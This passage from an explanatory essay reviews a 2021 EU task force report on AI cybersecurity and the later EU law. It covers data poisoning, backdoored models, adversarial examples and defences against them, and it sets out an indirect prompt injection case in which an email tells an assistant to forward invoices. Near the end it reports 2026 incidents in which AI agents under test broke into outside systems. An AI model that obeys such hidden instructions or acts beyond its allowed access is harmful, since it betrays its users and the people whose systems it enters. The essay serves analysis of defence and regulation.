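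The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 6, where "cannot be assessed" should be "can be assessed only in part". Nobody can test ordinary software exhaustively either, yet engineers estimate from samples how often it will fail. Taddeo reasonably replies that samples show how a system handles typical inputs, while an attacker looks for the untypical one that breaks it. But Vassilev and colleagues describe randomised smoothing, a technique that allows a partial assessment. The system classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives the most common answer. For some images, this makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. The proof wouldn't necessarily cover tape on a stop sign, but it does assess robustness within stated limits.

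Step 5 has become stronger since 2021, because Souly and colleagues have trained backdoored models of the kind Taddeo had in mind, which have a good record and a dormant flaw.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

The 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group made "trustworthy AI" the EU's preferred term without requiring anyone to give up control. Human oversight and technical robustness are two of their seven requirements. The guidelines also mention data poisoning and call for fallback plans. Their glossary acknowledges that people don't usually speak of trust as a property of machines, and extends the idea to the people and processes behind a system.

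Taddeo is therefore attacking a meaning of "trust" that the expert group didn't use. Most of the dispute is about the word, since the group could have adopted all her practical proposals without changing the title of its guidelines.

A certificate describes a system as it was when it was examined, but Taddeo wants the system monitored around the clock for as long as it is in use. That is a more demanding standard than a general requirement of oversight.

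It is also unclear whether the label "trustworthy" makes people careless. Jean-Marc Rickli, another adviser to the task force, points to drivers who had accidents because they followed their satellite navigation without question. These accidents show that people rely too much on machines, but not that the label causes them to. An experiment could test this by giving operators the same faulty system under different labels and counting how many errors they catch. The label "reliable" might not make them any more careful, since in everyday English a reliable car is one that its owner doesn't need to keep checking.

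### Bryson: somebody built it

Joanna Bryson reaches the same recommendation by a different argument. She defines intelligence as the ability to do the right thing at the right time. On this definition, intelligence is a form of computation, and artificial intelligence is computation by an artefact that people design, build and operate for a purpose.

Bryson thinks people forget this when a machine seems intelligent, and that security suffers. Developers expect the system to learn for itself, as a child would, and neglect ordinary engineering. Some don't record the settings that produced their main results. Consumers put devices with cameras and microphones in their children's bedrooms. Companies may claim that an algorithm is as unknowable as a human brain in order to avoid regulation, although she doesn't name a company that has done so.

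Bryson concedes that nobody can say what every weight in a neural network means. But people chose the type of model, the training data, the settings and the tests used to decide when it was ready for release, and an auditor can check all those choices. Responsibility also has to stay with people, because no penalty would motivate an AI system to behave better.

This is a better argument than Taddeo's for making companies accountable, because it doesn't depend on a special definition of trust. It also answers the excuse that a system is too complex to regulate. However, it does less to keep a system secure. An audit can reveal that a company never checked where its data came from, but it may well miss 250 bad documents among hundreds of millions.

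### Do the remedies work?

Taddeo proposes three practices, all of which appear in the fourth recommendation. One is for companies to develop their models in-house and to collect and check their own data, especially for critical infrastructure. This prevents attacks through a cloud provider or a careless supplier. It is realistic for a small model that monitors a power station's pumps, but a hospital that wants a language model can't write 260 billion tokens of training text itself, so it will depend on other people's data.

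Another defence is adversarial training. Developers generate altered inputs designed to fool the model, label them correctly and add them to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues list it among the few defences against input attacks that have remained effective. However, it takes a lot of computing power and usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. Taddeo warns that the benefit depends on how good the simulated attacker is.

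Her third proposal is to keep a clone of the system in a controlled environment and compare the two. If the system in use starts to behave differently from the clone, something may have changed it. This could have helped with a case like Tay, which went wrong after release. But a clone made after poisoning has the same flaw, so if both copies receive the trigger, both misbehave and the comparison reveals no difference. An altered stop sign would likewise fool both copies. With a system that keeps learning, some difference is normal, and the operator has to work out whether it comes from learning or from an attack.

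A separately built monitoring system would avoid copying the flaw, but Martin Dion notes in his contribution to the report that it would also have to be complex and could itself be biased or flawed. F-Secure suggests monitoring three things: whether inputs resemble the system's training data, how its internal parameters change, and what it does as a result. If something looks wrong, the operator can take over or restore an earlier version. A person can do this only if the system runs slowly enough to allow checks, which is a drawback in cyber defence, where speed is much of the reason for using AI.

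The thirteenth recommendation asks companies to install mechanisms that detect attacks and activate a fallback plan. Some task force members doubted that the technology was mature enough, and they were right about carefully designed input attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and that detecting them is as hard as building a model that resists them. Poisoning that damages a model's general performance is easier to notice. The most useful part of the recommendation is the alert when a system leaves its specified limits, because a company can switch to its fallback without knowing whether an attack, a broken sensor or bad weather caused the problem.

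The report's worst technical advice is in its fifteenth recommendation, which lists "defensive distillation" among the ways to make AI more reliable. In this method, a developer trains one network, then trains a second on the probabilities the first assigns to each answer. Early tests suggested that this cut the success rate of input attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it stopped two known methods of attack.

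In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified a standard attack and fooled a distilled network on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits. Their fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced three new attacks that succeeded on 100% of images. Distillation had hidden the signal that older attacks used to find damaging changes, but the damaging changes were still there. The task force recommended distillation almost five years later, in a list that also includes randomisation. Randomisation has held up better, since randomised smoothing is a form of it.

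The fourteenth recommendation is a secure development life cycle, in which developers consider security at every stage from the first idea to deployment and keep monitoring the system afterwards. They decide early how much the system may do without human approval, and reassess the risks before giving it more freedom. They design a kill switch and check that it works. They also store successive versions of the model so that they can restore an earlier one. These measures limit the damage when other defences fail, though they don't make a model immune to attack.

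### Instructions hidden in text

A successful attack on a system that sorts images or files usually produces a wrong label. Language models that use tools can do more harm because they can read email, search files, run programs and send messages. They also take instructions in ordinary language.

This makes prompt injection possible. In the direct form, a user writes a request that gets around the developer's rules. In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Suppose an assistant is summarising a person's inbox, and one message tells it to forward all invoices to an address. The model receives both the person's request and the attacker's instruction as text, and may follow both. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, its training data or the person's password.

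Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection as a way to disrupt a system, corrupt its output or compromise private information. In the blog post *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison quotes an earlier edition of the NIST classification, which found that there was "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" to adversarial prompting.

Pupillo and colleagues did not foresee this form of attack, but it is covered by their general principle that the environment should count as part of the attack surface, because a language model's environment includes every document it opens. Taddeo's preference for control also makes more sense for language models than it did for image classifiers. An owner who can't be sure that the assistant will ignore hidden instructions can still limit its access to what its work requires, and prevent it from sending money or deleting files without approval.

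## What developers and users of AI should be required to do

No technical defence stops every attack, so Pupillo and colleagues also propose duties for the organisations that build or use AI.

### The suitability test

The twelfth recommendation is a test that everyone involved in developing or deploying a system would carry out beforehand. It has five factors:

- Value: the economic and social benefits of using the system.
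- Ease of attack: for example, whether an attacker can obtain or recreate the training data.
- Damage: how likely an attack is, and what would follow from it.
- Opportunity cost: the benefits lost by not using the system.
- Alternatives: whether something other than AI could deliver the same benefits.

The result can be a yes or no, or a decision about how much the system may do without human approval.

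As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that reads the symptoms emergency patients type into a tablet and ranks the patients by urgency. Its value is that it would cut urgent patients' average wait from 30 minutes to 20. Any patient could easily attack the system by exaggerating their symptoms. Tampering with the model is harder, but the supplier trained it on a public dataset, so an attacker could build a similar model to practise on. Exaggeration would delay other patients by a few minutes. A poisoned model that rated heart attacks as minor could kill patients, though this is much less likely. The opportunity cost of not using the system is that urgent patients would keep waiting 30 minutes. Hiring two more nurses instead would cut the wait to 23 minutes.

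The hospital might have a nurse rate every patient and allow the system only to raise that rating. A poisoned model could then no longer lower the rating of a patient with a heart attack, although it could still delay treatment by moving too many other people up the queue. The nurse should also enter a rating before seeing the system's. Pupillo and colleagues describe a "half-automation problem", in which people supervising an almost fully automatic system stop paying attention to it.

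In this example, the test counts the same ten minutes twice, once as the value of adopting the system and again as the opportunity cost of not adopting it. The hospital needs to know whether the gain over the best alternative, which is only three minutes, is worth the added risk. The test also gives no weights to the factors, so two careful assessors could reach opposite decisions.

The test is still useful because it makes the buyer ask whether AI is needed at all. Pupillo and colleagues think many companies skip this question because they believe their reputation and competitive position depend on adopting AI. The test would also record the system's purpose, so if the hospital later used the urgency scores to set staffing levels, an auditor could see that nobody had assessed the risks of that use.

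### Records, audits and incident plans

Under the fifteenth recommendation, developers would keep "cybersecure pedigrees", which are protected records of where each software library and training dataset came from. They would also log who changed the code, when and why, and keep the model's parameters, its training procedure and evidence of testing before release. Where lives depend on the system, as with surgical robots, they would keep detailed logs of what it did.

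These records make it easier to recover from an attack, though they don't prevent one. A company that learns a dataset was poisoned can look up which models it trained on that dataset, instead of having to suspect all its models.

Under the sixteenth recommendation, organisations would make models "fully auditable" at the point of failure and keep the information for later analysis, for example by a court. Under the seventeenth, they would write a plan for responding to attacks and map which systems share data or models. If a hospital trained its triage and bed-planning systems on the same patient records, staff would know from the map to check both after an attack. The map is one of the cheapest measures in the report and probably one of the most useful.

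### What some members objected to

Some task force members thought the suitability test was impractical because companies adopt AI so quickly that requiring it for "each and every AI system" would stifle innovation. The objection is fair, since the recommendation doesn't exempt minor systems. However, Pupillo and colleagues write elsewhere that security requirements should depend on the risk of a product's intended use. Applying that principle would address most of the objection, since a spam filter might require only a few questions, while a triage system might require the full test.

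Some members also objected that keeping records of testing could be disproportionate, intrusive and hard to reconcile with the GDPR. The hospital's supplier, for example, might test its system on real patients' records. If it stored those records so that auditors could repeat the tests, it would create another copy that thieves could steal. The text partly meets this concern, since it says only that the records should "preferably" include the tests themselves and would limit logs of a running system to the time strictly necessary. The supplier could instead store made-up cases, though these might leave out the unusual patients on whom the system fails.

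Members also doubted that full auditability was feasible or affordable. The report suggests that a trusted third party could do the audit, so that the company wouldn't have to publish its data. This would protect secrets but wouldn't reduce the cost. To address cost, the report proposes evaluating the volume of input data before requiring detailed logs for non-critical uses, so that small firms wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

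Whether a full audit is feasible depends on whether the auditor must reproduce a failure or explain it. An auditor can usually reproduce a failure if the company has saved the input and the exact version of the model. Explaining why a neural network gave that answer is much harder. The members were right to doubt that companies could always explain failures, but requiring them to make failures reproducible would be reasonable for high-risk systems.

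### Public buyers, certificates and regulators

The second recommendation is for public bodies to enforce and test security requirements when they buy AI. In some critical sectors, a supplier would have to follow ethical and safety principles to win a contract. Pupillo and colleagues hope this will bring AI safety to the attention of company boards. A government can start using procurement this way without waiting for a new law, but doing so has no effect on companies that don't sell to the state.

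The fifth recommendation is for ENISA to coordinate certification, with assessments before deployment and throughout a product's life. The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act had already created a framework for certificates. Pupillo and colleagues noted that because these were voluntary, the market would decide how much they mattered.

The task force also warned that rules would fail without regulators who had the money and expertise to enforce them. The GDPR had given several national data protection authorities much more work without a matching increase in staff or funds. The task force feared the same would happen with AI, which turned out to be one of its more accurate predictions.

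### Privacy law

Security tools process a lot of personal data. Even an internet address that changes with each session counts as personal data in some circumstances. The seventh recommendation is therefore for more study and guidance on the GDPR, especially two of its recitals, the explanatory passages before a law's binding articles.

Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises network security as a "legitimate interest", one of the legal grounds for using personal data, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. This is hard to apply to AI, because a detection tool may work better the more data it has. Recital 71 concerns fully automated decisions, which the GDPR generally prohibits when they seriously affect a person. EU or national law can authorise them, including to keep a service secure. A bank's system that locks customers out after a suspicious login might need such a law,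 and Pupillo and colleagues found it unclear how detailed the law would have to be.

The eighth recommendation deals with mixed datasets, such as a factory log that contains both machine temperatures and employees' names. The GDPR covers the names, and a looser regulation covers the temperatures. But if someone can work out who was on duty from the machine data alone, that data becomes personal too, and companies may still treat it as if the GDPR didn't apply.

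The third recommendation, which encourages companies to share security data across borders, is also in some tension with the suitability-testing advice to consider restricting data sharing for critical systems. The two usually involve different data. For example, a bank can share the address an attack came from without sharing the records that trained its fraud detector. But a shared collection of malware that companies use to train their detectors also shows attackers what those detectors have learned.

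The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, partly answered the question about recital 49 in a December 2024 opinion on AI models. It gave improving threat detection as an example of a possible legitimate interest. A company still has to show that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned.

### The AI Act's cybersecurity clause

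The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act required high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their "use or performance". It called for measures to prevent and control data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on flaws in the model. In a commentary published the same day, Pupillo and colleagues wrote that the text "could more clearly state some additional and necessary steps", and listed logs, records of origin and audits.

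The clause became Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The adopted wording, which the German data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, is broader in several ways:

- It protects a system's outputs as well as its use and performance.
- It covers the poisoning of pre-trained components, which is important because many developers build on someone else's model.
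- It adds confidentiality attacks, such as extracting private training data.
- It requires measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, as well as to prevent and control them.

This meets only part of the task force's criticism. The clause lists more attacks and now covers what happens after an attack starts, but it still doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or how many attacks a system must withstand. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, a system needs an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity throughout its life. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details.

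Other articles are closer to the task force's list. They require developers of high-risk systems to document where their training data came from, keep signed and dated test reports, and build systems that log events automatically.

### What applies in December 2026

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted in July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

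The EU gave two main reasons for the delay. The harmonised standards, which are technical documents a company can follow to be presumed to comply with the law, were still not ready in July. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The task force had warned of a similar problem, but its concern was underfunded authorities, and some of these did not exist yet.

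The postponement means more high-risk systems will escape the duties, because those already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. But a private hospital could buy a triage system in 2027 and use it for years without the supplier ever having to meet Article 15. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to put off redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer.

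The *Digital Omnibus on AI* also addresses the kind of worry some task force members had about burdens. It lets small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger companies, use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

Other EU laws cover some of the same ground:

- **NIS2 Directive.** This requires organisations in 18 critical sectors, including health and energy, to manage cybersecurity risks and handle incidents. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was still urging them to transpose and implement it.
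- **Cyber Resilience Act.** This sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU and applies in full from 11 December 2027. The act as adopted set an earlier date, 11 September 2026, for manufacturers to start reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting. A high-risk AI system that meets the act's conditions will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.
- **Cybersecurity Act.** In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision that would, among other things, speed up the creation of certification schemes.

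The Action Plan creates no new duties for companies, but it gives ENISA several jobs. These include writing guidance on AI-powered attacks and providing, by the end of 2026, a secure platform where hospitals, power companies and others can try out AI for cyber defence. ENISA will also help the Commission write criteria for giving European organisations access to the most capable models. These responsibilities are larger than those ENISA had in 2021, but they don't amount to the certification role the task force wanted. For the uses listed in the AI Act, suppliers mostly assess their own systems, and outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems.

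### The most capable models, and agents that left their tests

Pupillo and colleagues wanted to judge an AI system's risk by its intended use. That is difficult for a general-purpose model, which may write poems for one customer and search for software flaws for another. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for these models. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable ones to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. This helps to prevent theft, which matters because a thief could run the model without its developer's safeguards.

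The July postponement did not affect Article 55, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information and access to a model, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Few other governments have comparable powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU with 19 other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only the EU had a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

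The Commission may soon use these powers in response to the incidents of summer 2026 in which AI models under test got into outside systems. Schwab and colleagues report that, in ten test runs, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents acting against real systems or people. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed such incidents.

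It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such tests. Some lawyers believe an exemption for research applies to them, according to "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (The Next Web, October 2026). The text gives this view some support, since the act applies to developers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU, and another paragraph exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

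But that exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is certainly acting in the real world. The companies could reply that the act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned the break-ins. Much of the dispute may depend on whether the company had already released the model in the EU when it ran the test. If it had, the exemption for testing before release would be hard to rely on. If not, the Commission would have a weaker case, even though the people whose systems were attacked suffered the same harm.

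### Did the report influence the law?

Many of the task force's proposals resemble later EU rules:

| Proposal | Later rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability test (12) | The AI Act requires risk management for high-risk systems, but no comparison with alternatives to AI | Partly adopted |
| Origins of software (15) | The Cyber Resilience Act requires a list of a product's main software components | Adopted, from December 2027 |
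| Origins of data, logs and test records (15) | The AI Act requires them for high-risk systems | Adopted for these systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Full audit after a failure (16) | The AI Act requires logs and documentation, but not that every failure can be reconstructed | Partly adopted |
| Incident plan and map of shared data and models (17) | NIS2 requires incident handling in critical sectors, but no such map | Partly adopted |
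| Security in public procurement (2) | The Cyber Resilience Act requires member states to take its security requirements into account when they buy products | Partly adopted |
| AI certification coordinated by ENISA (5) | Mostly self-assessment for the uses listed in the AI Act | Not adopted |

Similarities between the report's recommendations and EU rules are weak evidence that the report influenced those rules. The Commission's April 2021 draft already contained record-keeping duties, as Pupillo and colleagues acknowledged in their report five weeks later. Commission officials had attended the task force's meetings since 2019, so ideas could have passed in either direction. Security specialists were also independently recommending many of the same measures.

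The European Defence Agency, which contributed to the task force, has a copy of the report on its website. This is evidence that an EU body thought the report worth circulating, but not that it led anyone to change a law. An amendment that cited the report, or an account from one of the negotiators, would be much better evidence of that.
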